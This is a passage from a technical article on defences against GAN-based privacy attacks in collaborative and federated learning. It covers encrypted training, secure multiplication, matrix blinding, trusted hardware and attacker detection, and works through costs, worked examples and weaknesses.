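2. Each party computes a gradient from its own readable data and the encrypted weights. The result is also encrypted.
3. The parties add up the encrypted gradients.
4. The first party uses the sum to update the encrypted weights and sends out the new ones.

Hospital A, for example, receives an encryption of the weight 2. It subtracts its average stay of 4 days and gets an encryption of −2, its gradient. It never learns the weight or the gradient.

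Real networks also require multiplying encrypted numbers by one another, which additively homomorphic encryption doesn't allow. POSEIDON uses a scheme that supports both addition and multiplication, and it approximates functions such as ReLU with polynomials, which need only those two operations. Each multiplication reduces the number of further multiplications a ciphertext can support. After a few, the parties have to refresh the ciphertext together, which again requires every secret key.

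A GAN attacker in this system can generate a fake image and run it through the encrypted model on its own computer, at least until the ciphertexts need refreshing. But the score is encrypted, and so is the gradient it needs to improve the image. The attacker could in theory use the encrypted gradient to update its generator, but the generator would then be encrypted too, and the attacker would need the other parties to refresh its ciphertexts to continue. Even then, it could not decrypt the resulting picture of Alice.

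The active attack fails for the same reason. The attacker can still train on mislabelled examples, which could make the model worse, but it can't use the model's response to improve its fakes.

Sav and colleagues prove these guarantees only for parties that follow the protocol. An attacker can mislabel its own data and still follow the protocol, which doesn't check labels. The guarantees don't cover an attacker that cheats in the cryptographic steps. It could, for instance, give the others an encrypted weight to decrypt when they expect an encrypted prediction, and they couldn't tell the two apart. Sav and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a party show that it has followed the protocol without revealing its data, but they leave the additional overhead to future work.

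If the parties decrypt the model after training so that they can use it, every participant receives a readable network. Hitaj and colleagues note that a participant can always apply model inversion or a similar attack to a finished model, although model inversion failed on the convolutional network in their digit test. The attacker still has less to work with than in ordinary federated learning because it sees only the finished model, as in Pathak and colleagues' scheme.

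POSEIDON instead keeps the trained model encrypted and lets people query it. A user encrypts an image, the parties run it through the model, and they convert the encrypted answer so that only the user can decrypt it. The user may be one of the participants, so a GAN attacker among them could submit generated images and read the scores.

An attacker who sees only scores can still carry out the attack, but slowly. To estimate how to change an image of 784 pixels, the attacker can submit the original image and then a copy for each pixel with that pixel slightly altered, which takes 785 queries. On handwritten digits, POSEIDON can answer 864,000 queries an hour, enough for about 1,100 such estimates. With 64 images in each training step, the attacker could train the generator for about 17 steps an hour. More efficient methods of estimation exist, so the real attack could be faster. Sav and colleagues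 treat attacks on predictions as out of scope and recommend limiting the number of queries or adding noise to the answers. Query limits are easy to enforce here because all the parties must cooperate to produce each answer.

### What encryption costs

Encrypting only the updates has little effect on accuracy. Phong and colleagues report that their system was as accurate as ordinary deep learning on the combined data and describe the overhead as tolerable. The main drawback is the size of the messages. A Paillier ciphertext is twice as long as the modulus $n$, so the common 2,048-bit $n$ gives 4,096-bit ciphertexts. If each ciphertext contains one 16-bit number, the upload grows by a factor of 256.

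Participants can avoid most of this overhead by packing many numbers into one ciphertext, leaving enough space for each sum. The sum of 16-bit numbers from 1,024 participants can take up to 26 bits, so a ciphertext has room for 78 numbers, and the upload grows by a factor of about 3.3.

Secure aggregation adds less traffic than homomorphic encryption. For 1,024 users and updates with about a million 16-bit entries, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that traffic grows by a factor of 1.73, from 2.1 to 3.6 megabytes per user. For 16,384 users and about 17 million entries, the factor is 1.98. Most of the increase is again room for the sum. With 1,024 users, each entry takes 26 bits instead of 16, which alone increases traffic by a factor of 1.63. The keys and shares make up the rest. In 2026, Raggio and colleagues found no measurable computation or communication overhead with four centres, though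 they expect overhead to rise with the number of participants.

Training on an encrypted model takes far more computation. The table shows Sav and colleagues' results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. "Pooled data" refers to the same network trained in one place without encryption.

| Data | Parties | Training time | Accuracy, POSEIDON | Accuracy, pooled data | Accuracy, one party alone |
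|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 88 minutes | 89.9% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 175 hours | 51.8% | 54.6% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 1,404 hours | 41.1% | 43.6% | 8.2% |

Encryption, approximation and the division of the data together reduce accuracy by two to three percentage points. Collaboration is still worthwhile with 50 parties, but on MNIST with ten, each party gains only about two points over training alone. The MNIST network took 1,000 rounds of about five seconds each. Sav and colleagues extrapolated the times for the other two networks from a single round and simulated the accuracy. The networks are small by today's standards, but training the largest would have taken 58 days.

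Encrypted training reduces accuracy much less than the noise in Shokri and Shmatikov's scheme does. POSEIDON trained a convolutional network to recognise digits with more than 94% accuracy with 30, 90 and 150 participants. The noisy scheme reached similar accuracy on the same kind of network only with a privacy budget of at least 10 per parameter, and the GAN attack still worked at a budget of 10.

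POSEIDON works only for groups whose members are always online, because every party must take part in each refresh. This is realistic for a few dozen hospitals but not for phones. Even with ten parties and a small network of 32 inputs, setting up the keys required 3.8 gigabytes of communication.

Sav and colleagues also compared POSEIDON with systems in which participants split their data into random-looking shares and send them to a few outside servers. On one digit-recognition network, POSEIDON took 73.1 hours with three parties, while FALCON, which uses three servers, took 0.56 hours and was slightly more accurate. But FALCON requires participants to send their data off their premises, even if only as shares, and to trust that at least two of the three servers are honest.

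## Third parties that keep the model from participants

POSEIDON keeps the shared model from its participants by encrypting it, which makes training slow. A third party that holds neither the data nor the model can provide similar protection with ordinary arithmetic. Two schemes designed against the GAN attack use such a party. One keeps the parameters from the participants, and the other gives them a scrambled version. Both schemes fail if the third party colludes with certain other parties.

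### Training without the parameters

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Secure collaborative deep learning against GAN attacks in the internet of things*, describe their protocol as the first designed specifically against GAN attacks in collaborative learning. The server keeps the parameters, the participants keep their data, and the two sides train the model by exchanging messages. The protocol has separate algorithms for different layers of a convolutional network.

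The abstract gives no details of these algorithms. According to a survey that Fu co-wrote, *Research and Challenge of Distributed Deep Learning Privacy and Security Attack* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021), they are based on an improved version of the Du–Atallah protocol, which multiplies two numbers that belong to different parties.

Suppose a participant has a pixel with the value $u$ = 3 and the server has a weight $v$ = 4. A helper, who knows neither number, supplies random ones. The steps follow the basic version in Niitsoo, Toft and colleagues (2010), in *Highly optimized 3-party protocols for Sharemind*, with two signs corrected:

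1. The helper picks $r_1$ = 5 and $r_2$ = 7. It sends 5 to the participant and 7 to the server, and keeps the product, 35.
2. The participant sends the server $u - r_1$ = −2, and the server sends the participant $v - r_2$ = −3.
3. The participant computes $r_1(v-r_2)$ = −15, and the server computes $v(u-r_1)$ = −8.

The three results are shares of the product, since −15 − 8 + 35 = 12. In general,

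$$r_1(v-r_2)+v(u-r_1)+r_1r_2=uv.$$

Sharemind, the system Niitsoo and colleagues worked on, keeps only the remainder of each number after division by 2³². A masked pixel is then equally likely to be any of about four billion values, whatever the real pixel is, so it gives the server no information about the real pixel.

A neuron adds up many such products. If a second pixel has the value 2 and its weight is −1, the parties repeat the steps with new random numbers and get shares of −2. Each party then adds its two shares, and the three totals add up to 10, although nobody has seen 12, −2 or 10. Convolutional layers apply a small set of weights at every position in the image, so the same method works for these layers.

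ReLU is harder because the parties have to find out whether a number is negative without revealing it. In Niitsoo and colleagues' timings, comparing numbers took several times as long as multiplying them.

This design removes the second step of the attack that Hitaj and colleagues described, in which the attacker downloads and copies the model. Without a copy, the attacker can't calculate how to change a fake image so that it scores higher for the victim's class. As in POSEIDON, the attacker can still train on mislabelled fakes but can't learn from the model's response.

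For this to work, the participant must not receive the intermediate results either. If it received the weighted sum for an image it submitted, it could choose one whose first pixel is 1 and whose other pixels are 0, and the sum would be the first weight, 4. With 784 such images, one for each pixel, it could read every weight in the first layer of a network for handwritten digits.

The gradients need the same protection. In split learning, which Zhou and colleagues describe, a participant runs the first layers of the network and sends the result to the server, which runs the rest and sends back the gradient at the split. An attacker could submit a fake labelled as the victim's class, then pass the returned gradient back through its own layers to the generator to improve the fake, without seeing the server's layers. These submissions would also train the model to accept the fakes, which would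 make it a worse discriminator, but hiding half of the parameters is still not enough.

The protocol also leaves one party, the server, with a readable model. A curious server could train a generator against it, as any participant could in ordinary federated learning. The server doesn't see the participants' data or, if the protocol works as intended, their separate gradients. It would therefore have less information than the server in Wang and colleagues' attack, but it would still have a working discriminator for every class.

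In the abstract, Chen and colleagues report good accuracy and efficiency on two real datasets, but they neither name the datasets nor give figures.

### Matrix blinding

In the second scheme, participants train locally, as in federated learning, but some of the parameters they receive are scrambled. Nanjing University of Science and Technology's *Joint deep learning method capable of resisting generative adversarial network attacks* (2019), a patent, lists four kinds of party:

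- The *parameter server* starts the training, updates the model and distributes it. The patent assumes that this server is semi-honest.
- The *blinding server* is an additional cloud server that does not collude.
- *Loyal users* are trusted participants.
- *Common trainers* are all the other participants, and any of them may be a GAN attacker.

*MP-CLF* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a framework from the same group, also blinds the trainers' data and specific model parameters. It is designed for fully connected networks.

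Matrix blinding uses the fact that a fully connected layer multiplies a matrix of weights, $W$, by the image, $x$. Choose a secret invertible matrix $M$, replace the image by $x' = Mx$ and replace the weights by $W' = WM^{-1}$. The two changes cancel:

$$W'x' = WM^{-1}Mx = Wx.$$

The available summary of the patent and the abstract of MP-CLF don't give the exact formulas, so the following example shows the general technique. Take two pixels and two neurons, with

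$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W'=WM^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

| | Original | Blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| First neuron | 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 4 |
| Second neuron | 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 | 3 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 7 |

The later layers receive 4 and 7 in both cases, so blinding doesn't reduce accuracy apart from rounding.

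An attacker who has only $W'$ can still download the model, but this copy is a poor discriminator for training a generator of ordinary images. The second neuron's true weights are 3 and 1, so the attacker should brighten both pixels to increase its output. The blinded weights are 3 and −2, so the attacker's generator would darken the second pixel instead. At best, the generator would learn to imitate blinded images. With 784 pixels and a random $M$, these look like noise, because every blinded pixel is a mixture of all the original ones.

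A trainer that can blind images of its own choice can easily recover the weights. For example, if it obtains the blinded versions of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are (1, 0) and (1, 1), multiplying them by $W'$ gives (1, 3) and (2, 1), the two columns of $W$. For digits, 784 images would be enough to recover the whole first layer. Using a new $M$ for every image would not help, because the outputs are the same whichever matrix hides the weights. A secure version has to keep a trainer from seeing the correct outputs for images it knows, or limit how many it sees while the weights stay the same. It would be worth checking how MP-CLF handles this before using it.

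The loyal users probably help with pre-training. Chen and colleagues divide users into groups and pre-train the model, which they say improves training and strengthens the model's protection. The patent also mentions a stronger initialisation method. If only loyal users take part in pre-training, a common trainer doesn't see the early versions of the model. But somebody has to decide who is loyal, and the GAN attacker looks like a normal participant. A group of hospitals might agree on a few trusted members, but a phone network operator has little basis for choosing them.

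Chen and colleagues tested MP-CLF on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They report that it completely resisted the GAN attack and was computationally efficient, though the abstract has no accuracy figures or running times. Neither dataset contains faces. Some of the same researchers later worked on detecting the attacker instead, in *DeGain* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

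### When the third party colludes or fails

*A Robust Adversary Detection-Deactivation Method for Metaverse-oriented Collaborative Deep Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 protocol as based on a trusted third party. Zhou and colleagues list it under secure multi-party computation, which they define as computation without one. Both descriptions make some sense. A helper that only supplies random numbers never sees the images or model weights, so participants don't have to trust it with their data, but they do have to trust it to keep the random numbers secret.

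In the multiplication example, the server received −2 from the participant. If the helper tells the server that $r_1$ was 5, the server adds 5 to −2 and gets the pixel, 3. If the helper tells the participant that $r_2$ was 7, the participant adds 7 to −3 and gets the weight, 4. A GAN attacker who bribes the helper can therefore recover the whole model and run the original attack.

Matrix blinding has the same weakness, because anyone who obtains $M$ can undo the blinding. The update for a fully connected first layer can reveal the image behind it, as the first section explained. With blinding, a parameter server that extracts the image gets only the blinded version, (3, 1). If the blinding server passes on $M$, the parameter server can recover the original, (2, 1). A trainer who obtains $M$ can turn $W'$ back into $W$.

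Both schemes therefore need a third party that is independent of the server and of every participant. Two virtual machines rented from the same cloud company hardly meet this condition, because one insider or court order could expose both. A federation of hospitals could ask a university to run the helper, although the university may have its own hospital in the federation. Splitting the helper's role among several organisations would make collusion harder but would require more messages.

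A third party can also do damage without colluding. If it goes offline, training stops, and if it sends the wrong random numbers, the products are wrong. For example, if the helper reports its share as 36 instead of 35, the product becomes 13, and neither the server nor the participant can detect the error. Niitsoo and colleagues guarantee security only if at most one of the three parties is corrupt and that party follows the protocol. Stronger protocols attach authentication codes to the shares so that the parties can detect a false one, but this adds computation.

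The main drawback of the interactive design is the amount of communication it needs. A first layer with 100 neurons for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has 78,400 weights. The parties can reuse the mask of a pixel or a weight for all of its multiplications in one training step. For a batch of 50 images, they exchange 78,400 masked weights and 39,200 masked pixels, and the helper sends the same number of random values. At four bytes per number, that is 0.94 megabytes per step. In federated learning, a participant downloads and uploads this layer once per round, which takes 0.63 megabytes. With 60 training steps per round, as in the example from the first section, the interactive design needs 56 megabytes, about 90 times as much. The 56 megabytes cover only the forward pass through this one layer. The helper could save nearly half by sending short seeds from which the others generate the random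 values.

The participant must also stay connected during every step. Zhou and colleagues consider multi-party computation suitable for small groups but poorly suited to large numbers of users, because of the communication it requires. Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2025) likewise note that it scales poorly for training generative models. For GANs trained by several parties, they propose using it only for the discriminator and leaving the generator public. Matrix blinding avoids most of this communication because participants train locally.

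Even if all the parties follow the protocol, they have to decide what happens to the finished model. As with POSEIDON, giving each participant a readable copy gives a GAN attacker one fixed discriminator. If the server keeps the model and answers queries, participants depend on the server for every prediction, and a hospital would have to send it patient data or run the interactive protocol again. Keeping the model on the server doesn't fully protect it either. Zhou and colleagues describe attacks that send a model many queries and use its labels and confidence scores to build an imitation, which an attacker could use as a discriminator. The server would therefore have to limit queries or return only the label.

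### Trusted hardware instead of a third party

A trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor that Google's newest training system uses, can do the third party's work. The processor issues a signed report that contains a fingerprint of the program it is running, and the manufacturer vouches for the signing key. Participants check the report and then set up an encrypted connection directly to the program. They have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of relying on two organisations not to collude.

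What this hides, and from whom, depends on where the hardware is and what the program releases.

| Use of the hardware | Hidden from the server's operator | Hidden from participants |
|---|---|---|
| Server adds up updates | Individual updates | Individual updates, but not the shared model |
| Server does all the training | Participants' data | Intermediate models, unless the operator passes them on |
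| Participants train inside it | Depends on the server | The shared model |

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) covers the first use. Its method hides each update even from a malicious server but, like secure aggregation, has no effect on a GAN attacker.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of Google's platform, built for statistics, in which phones tag their encrypted data with the processing steps they allow. The server-side training that Daly and colleagues built on this platform also disrupts the active GAN attack. The attacker has to submit its mislabelled fakes before training starts, when there is no model to train a generator against, and can't adjust them during training. It could study the finished model on its phone and upload better fakes for the next one,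 but it would get one turn every few weeks instead of one per round.

However, Daly and colleagues designed the system to protect the data from the operator, and the operator does receive readable models. In their example, a program trains for 1,000 rounds and releases a model with added noise every ten rounds. A GAN attacker working for the operator would get 100 successive discriminators, and the noise, not the hardware, would have to protect a participant's class. The hardware does stop the operator from getting extra models by restarting the program. If the program fails in round 206, it can resume only from a state saved in rounds 200 to 205. Otherwise the operator could get the same round's model twice with different noise and learn more by comparing the two.

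Using a protected environment is much faster than encrypted training. Google has trained models with up to ten million parameters this way, and one English model took three weeks on as few as 14 machines. Larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment.

Only the third use in the table hides the model from participants while they train on their own premises. Daly and colleagues cite Intel's OpenFL, which can run protected programs on participants' machines to keep the model secret and let the server check which code produced an update. A GAN attacker would have the model on its machine but could not read it. The attacker could still feed in mislabelled fakes, because the server's check covers the program, not the data, but as in the 2021 protocol it would not see the effect.

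The weak point is that the attacker owns the machine. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes ways that information leaks from Google's platform although the data stay encrypted. One attack targets a program that counts users by app and type of phone. The attacker adds fake users who all have Android phones, then learns which phone the target has from the length of an encrypted message between two servers. After the target's data arrive, the message is 190 bytes long if the target uses Reddit on Android, like one of the fake users, and 217 bytes if the target uses it on an iPhone. In another attack, the amount of memory in use reveals whether the target has added a new group.

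Bell-Clark and colleagues fixed the first leak by adding a random amount of padding to the messages, and they propose a fix for the second. They list four more as open problems: the timing of messages, and the patterns of a program's data reads and writes, instruction fetches, and memory changes. Memory changes are a problem on the AMD processors they discuss because the same content in the same place always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when the content changes.

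Current methods of observing most of these patterns require full administrator access to the machine. On Google's servers, the attacker would have to be a malicious or compromised insider. But a participant that trains inside protected hardware on its own premises is the administrator. Bell-Clark and colleagues experimented with counting queries, so their results don't show that an attacker can read a neural network's weights this way. Still, a federation that relies on such hardware to stop a GAN attack gives the attacker physical possession of the device that is supposed to keep the model secret, and unlimited time to study it.

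## Detecting the attacker and cutting off training

A federation can also leave the shared model readable and try to catch whoever misuses it. The server monitors what participants download and upload. When it detects a possible attack, it slows training, blocks the suspect or discards the suspect's update. Three groups have designed such schemes against the GAN attack. The schemes need no third party or special hardware, but they work only if the attacker behaves differently from an honest participant in a way the server can see.

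### The buried point

In *A Method of Information Protection for Collaborative Deep Learning*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2021) proposed a scheme for medical data that encrypts the parameters in transit, uses a "buried point" to detect a GAN attack, and then changes the training settings so that the attacker's GAN fails to train.

Encryption in transit stops an eavesdropper between a hospital and the server, but not a participant, who has to decrypt the model to train it.

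"Buried point" is probably a literal translation of a Chinese software term for a tracking point, which programmers insert into an app to record what users do. The abstract doesn't describe where the point sits or what it measures, and it includes no detection rate, false-alarm rate or dataset. The check has to examine something that returns to the server, such as an upload or a request for the next model. A downloaded model is a list of numbers and contains no code to report how the attacker uses it. Software that comes with the model could report this, but the attacker runs that software on its own computer and can remove the reporting.

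The response to a detected attack is easier to reconstruct. Li and colleagues, who designed the adversary detection-deactivation method and are not the group behind LaDP-FL, credit Yan and colleagues with disabling the attack by adjusting the learning rate. They also summarise a finding that a GAN fails at both large and small learning rates because the generator's loss doesn't converge, but they attribute it, apparently by mistake, to an unrelated paper on networks with a fixed topology.

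### Why a GAN is sensitive to the learning rate

A classifier that trains alone has a fixed target because its data don't change, but in a GAN, each network's target moves whenever the other network learns. According to *Convergence of GANs Training* (2021), a higher learning rate speeds up training but is more likely to make it explode, while a lower rate slows it down.

GAN training also depends on the balance between the generator and the discriminator. According to *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023), when the generator learns too fast, the discriminator has to move to new regions before it has learned the old ones. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) therefore gives each network its own learning rate, chosen to keep the generator from disturbing the discriminator too much.

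A very small GAN shows how the two rates interact. Suppose every real example is the number 0 and the generator produces one number, $\theta$. The discriminator gives a number $x$ the score $\psi x$. It learns at rate $a$, and the generator learns at rate $b$. In each round the discriminator lowers the fake's score, with a penalty of $\psi^2/2$ that keeps $\psi$ small, and then the generator changes $\theta$ to raise the score:

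$$\psi\leftarrow\psi-a(\theta+\psi),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+b\psi.$$

The generator succeeds if $\theta$ settles at 0. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 1, $\psi$ starts at 0, and both rates are 0.5. In the first round $\psi$ falls to −0.5, so large numbers now get low scores, and the generator lowers $\theta$ to 0.75. After four rounds $\theta$ is almost exactly 0. It then overshoots to −0.11 and returns to 0 in smaller and smaller swings. With $b$ = 8 instead, the generator's updates are too large, and $\theta$ goes from 1 to −3, 7, −16 and 36.5.

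Eliminating $\psi$ from the two equations gives

$$\theta_{t+2}=(2-a-ab)\,\theta_{t+1}-(1-a)\,\theta_t,$$

which converges to 0 from any starting point exactly when $0<a<2$ and $0<b<4/a-2$.

| Discriminator's rate, $a$ | The generator's rate, $b$, must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 0.105 |
| 2 or more | No rate works |

In collaborative training, the server can control $a$, for instance by scaling the averaged update before adding it to the shared model. If the attacker uses $b$ = 0.5 and the server raises $a$ from 0.5 to 1.9, $\theta$ reaches 12 after ten rounds and keeps growing, so the attack fails. Yan and colleagues rely on this effect.

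### An attacker who retunes its generator

However, the attacker controls $b$. If it lowers $b$ to 0.05, $\theta$ is within 0.007 of the real value after 100 rounds. The server can defeat every choice of $b$ only by raising $a$ to 2 or more, but then $\psi$ never settles, even if the fakes stay the same, and the shared model is useless to everyone.

Lowering $a$ delays the attacker instead. With $b$ = 0.5, the swings shrink to a tenth of their size in about 7 rounds at $a$ = 0.5 and about 920 rounds at $a$ = 0.005. But honest training slows by a similar factor, since a discriminator trained on fixed data cuts its error to a tenth in about 3 rounds at the higher $a$ and about 460 at the lower one.

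These numbers don't apply to a real shared model, which has millions of parameters and has to separate many classes. Some settings may let a classifier learn while preventing any GAN from learning. Showing this would require an experiment in which the attacker can retune its generator after each change. Neither the abstract by Yan and colleagues nor the summary by Li and colleagues mentions such a test.

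The attacker can easily retune its generator. In the original GAN attack on handwritten digits, the shared model had a learning rate of 0.001 and the generator had a rate of 0.02, which the attackers chose because it worked better. The attacker can also choose how many steps the generator takes against each downloaded model. It can train ten generators, each at a different learning rate, against the same copy and keep the one whose pictures look sensible. It can also use copies it saved before the server changed anything.

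### Credentials, a check node and a firewall

Li and colleagues' scheme controls access to the model as well as checking uploads. They designed it for virtual shopping, where customers might contribute body measurements to a shared model that shows them in new clothes. It works as follows:

1. The server gives every participant a credential with a limited number of downloads. Anyone who asks for new parameters too often loses access until the server renews the credential.
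2. Participants train in separate time slots, so the server can trace a harmful upload to its sender.
3. The server attaches a "check node" to the model, an array whose dimensions record the number of classes, the number of colour channels and the image size. For ten classes of greyscale images with 100 × 100 pixels, the dimensions are 10 × 1 × 100 × 100. If the node comes back changed, the server suspects that the participant has added a class or trained on another type of image.
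4. The server tests each update on part of a pre-trained network and compares the result with a benchmark.
5. If either check fails, a "firewall" stops the update from changing the model, and specialists review the case. They can ban the participant permanently.

The firewall is a dropout layer, which normally sets a random share of the values passing through it to zero during training. At 100% dropout, it sets all of them to zero. By the chain rule, the gradient for any weight behind the layer is a product that includes the layer's own factor, so when that factor is 0, the gradient is 0 and the weight doesn't change. At 0% dropout, the factor is 1 and the update passes through unaltered.

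Blocking the attacker's updates protects the server's model against sabotage. It can also interrupt the active GAN attack, because the blocked updates never reach the victim. But the attacker keeps the copies of the model it has already downloaded. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attack runs locally and is hard to restrict after the download. Adding the firewall layer to the downloaded model would not help, since the attacker could delete it. They suggest that future work look for embedded signatures that destroy the parameters when someone uses them in a GAN, but they don't propose a design.

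The check node detects the original form of the attack, which adds an extra class for the fake samples, but not the cross-client version by Huang and colleagues, because that version needs no extra class. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, consider the original form unrealistic, as Wang and colleagues did.

The test on the pre-trained network relies on a drop in performance, which a GAN attack may not cause. In the original experiments, the false label made the shared model learn faster. In Huang and colleagues' tests on digits, the shared model could still reach about 99% accuracy while the attack succeeded.

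### The radar-image experiment

Li and colleagues tested their network on MSTAR, a set of aerial radar images of ten kinds of military target, including tanks, armoured carriers, howitzers and bulldozers. The set shows each target from several angles. The network processes each angle in a separate branch, so the server can run its quick test on one branch.

| | One branch | Four branches |
|---|---|---|
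| Accuracy | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Images per second | 127 | 47 |
| Parameters (millions) | 6.66 | 19.3 |

Using one branch is 2.7 times as fast as using four. The best accuracy in any test was 95.58%, although Li and colleagues call 91.83% the more robust figure. These results come from a network that they trained locally on a laptop. They show that the quick test takes little computation, but not that it finds attackers.

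The only evidence about the GAN attack is a set of sample pictures. In one group the generated images closely resemble the originals, and in the other they are mostly noise. Li and colleagues don't report the attack's success rate, the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. They also don't state how many downloads a credential allows, although the defence depends on that number. The noisy pictures may show only that a GAN fails when it gets nothing useful from the model.

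The time slots could also help the attacker, because the server doesn't average the uploads of participants who take turns.

### How many downloads the attack needs

In a GAN attack, the generator and the discriminator interact continuously on the attacker's own computer. The attacker therefore needs to download the model only once per round, and every honest participant in that round downloads it too. Li and colleagues instead assume that this interaction requires the attacker to contact the server unusually often.

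Huang and colleagues' results indicate roughly how low a limit on downloads would have to be. If the attacker receives the model only when the server selects it, its average number of downloads is the number of rounds the attack needed multiplied by the share of participants selected in each round.

| Participants | All selected | Half selected | 30% selected | 10% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
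| 10 | 20 | 25 | 29 | 15 |
| 50 | 77 | 45 | 22 | 21 |
| 100 | 393 | 60 | 33 | 19 |
| 200 | Attack failed | Attack failed | 59 | 32 |

When the server selected a tenth of the participants, 15 to 32 model downloads were enough for the attack to succeed. Honest participants in the same run download the model as often as the attacker does, so a download limit that stops the attacker also stops them.

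The limit might have to be much lower still. Zhu and colleagues ran the original attack under Federated Averaging with ten participants, and the generator produced clearly recognisable 3s after three rounds. With 100 participants, the images were worse but still looked like 3s. The attack failed on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, although they had not tuned its settings. In a small federation that trains on simple images, a credential would have to expire after two downloads, when the model has hardly begun to learn.

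A strict limit on model downloads can work if the federation also changes how it trains. Pathak and colleagues proposed the extreme case, a scheme that releases the model only once. Such a limit protects participants by giving everyone fewer models, but it doesn't identify anybody. Credentials are also tied to accounts, so an attacker with five accounts gets five times as many downloads. This is a real problem among phone users and a minor one among hospitals that know one another.

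Download limits catch a careless attacker who requests the model between its turns to get more discriminators. The server can prevent these extra downloads more simply by sending the model only to the participants it has selected.

### Recognising a tampered upload

DeGain, which Chen and colleagues developed after MP-CLF, inspects the uploads themselves. Before combining the participants' local models, the server extracts features from each model's parameters and feeds them to a meta-classifier, which labels the model as honest or tampered with. The meta-classifier was up to 90% accurate on MNIST digits and AT&T faces. Chen and colleagues report that DeGain defeated the GAN attack and barely affected the shared model's performance.

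The survey by Zhou and colleagues, two of whom later worked on DeGain, describes training such a meta-classifier to find models with hidden triggers. Researchers train many models of their own, some clean and some with a trigger, and teach the meta-classifier to tell them apart. This requires detailed knowledge of the model's structure, which a server has. It also requires a lot of computation, and the amount depends on the model's size. Chen and colleagues don't explain in DeGain's abstract how they obtained their training examples or which features they used.

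The last layer's gradients suggest why a tampered model might stand out. For one example, the gradient for a class's weights is $(p-y)\,h$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the class, $y$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and $h$ is the vector of the layer's input features. Suppose the attacker trains on a good fake of the victim's class $a$ under the label $c$, and the model gives it a probability of 0.95 for $a$ and 0.03 for $c$. The gradient is $0.95h$ for $a$ and $-0.97h$ for $c$, so training subtracts a multiple of $h$ from the weights for $a$ and adds almost the same multiple to the weights for $c$. A participant with correctly labelled examples of $c$ would rarely cause such a change, because the model already recognises most of them.

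The attacker can weaken this signal. If only a tenth of its examples labelled $c$ are fakes, the fakes have about a tenth of the effect on the update. But this weakens the false label's influence on the victim too, so the attack becomes slower as it becomes harder to detect. The attacker can also send honest updates in most rounds.

Experiments on sabotage show that attackers can weaken a known detector by adapting to it. In *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI*, 30% of the participants uploaded harmful updates while the federation trained a network on Alzheimer's scans. To detect them, the server used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal updates and rebuilds unusual ones badly. The detector's F1 score was 58% against attackers who ignored it, but fell to 33% against attackers who first adjusted their updates so that the autoencoder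 could rebuild them.

The final model was 64% accurate in both cases, because the server also gave suspicious updates less weight. That is a good result against sabotage, but this weighting would help less against a GAN attacker, who remains in the federation and receives every new model.

Another detector avoids fixed thresholds, which a patient attacker can learn to stay under. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025), the server generates samples near the model's decision boundaries and checks how each update behaves on them. The method targets poisoned updates, so it would have to detect a GAN attacker by the same effects on those samples.

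### The passive attacker

A passive attacker uploads an honest update. Whatever features a detector computes, they have the same distribution as those of an honest participant with the same data, and therefore

$$\Pr[\text{alarm}\mid\text{passive attacker}]=\Pr[\text{alarm}\mid\text{honest participant with the same data}].$$

A detector flags passive attackers as often as it flags honest participants, so one with fewer false alarms also catches fewer passive attackers. This applies to DeGain, which Chen and colleagues designed to find tampered uploads, to Li and colleagues' check node and performance test, and to the buried point if it examines uploads. If the buried point examines requests instead, a passive attacker can avoid detection by downloading the model on the normal schedule. Nothing then triggers the learning-rate cut-off.

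The exception is an attacker without real data, like the one in the original test with 41 participants. It has no honest update to send, and uploading nothing or copying an old update might attract attention.

A detector that forces attackers to be passive still has some value, because the passive attack produced much poorer digits than the active one in the original tests. A federation could estimate this benefit if it knew the detector's error rate, but neither Yan and colleagues nor Li and colleagues provide one.

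### False alarms

DeGain's 90% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tested models were honest. In a group of ten with one attacker, a detector that labelled everybody honest would also be 90% accurate. If DeGain instead caught 90% of tampered uploads and wrongly flagged 10% of honest ones, the server would flag the attacker an average of 0.9 times per round and the nine honest participants 0.9 times in total, so half of its alarms would be false. In a group of 100 with one attacker, eleven out of twelve alarms would be false.

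Discarding a flagged update for one round is cheap, and DeGain's small effect on the shared model suggests that honest participants can afford it. Expelling participants is more serious. If errors were independent, an honest participant would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 rounds. The server could wait for repeated alarms, but the attack can succeed quickly. With the three rounds that Zhu and colleagues' attacker needed, the options are:

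| Rule for expulsion | Chance of expelling the attacker | Chance of expelling at least one of nine honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Two alarms in three rounds | 97% | 23% |
| Three alarms in three rounds | 73% | 1% |

In practice, the server's errors are probably not independent from round to round. A hospital with unusual patients will send unusual updates in every round, so the server may flag it repeatedly. The one hospital that treats a rare disease is both the most likely victim of a GAN attack and likely to be falsely flagged.

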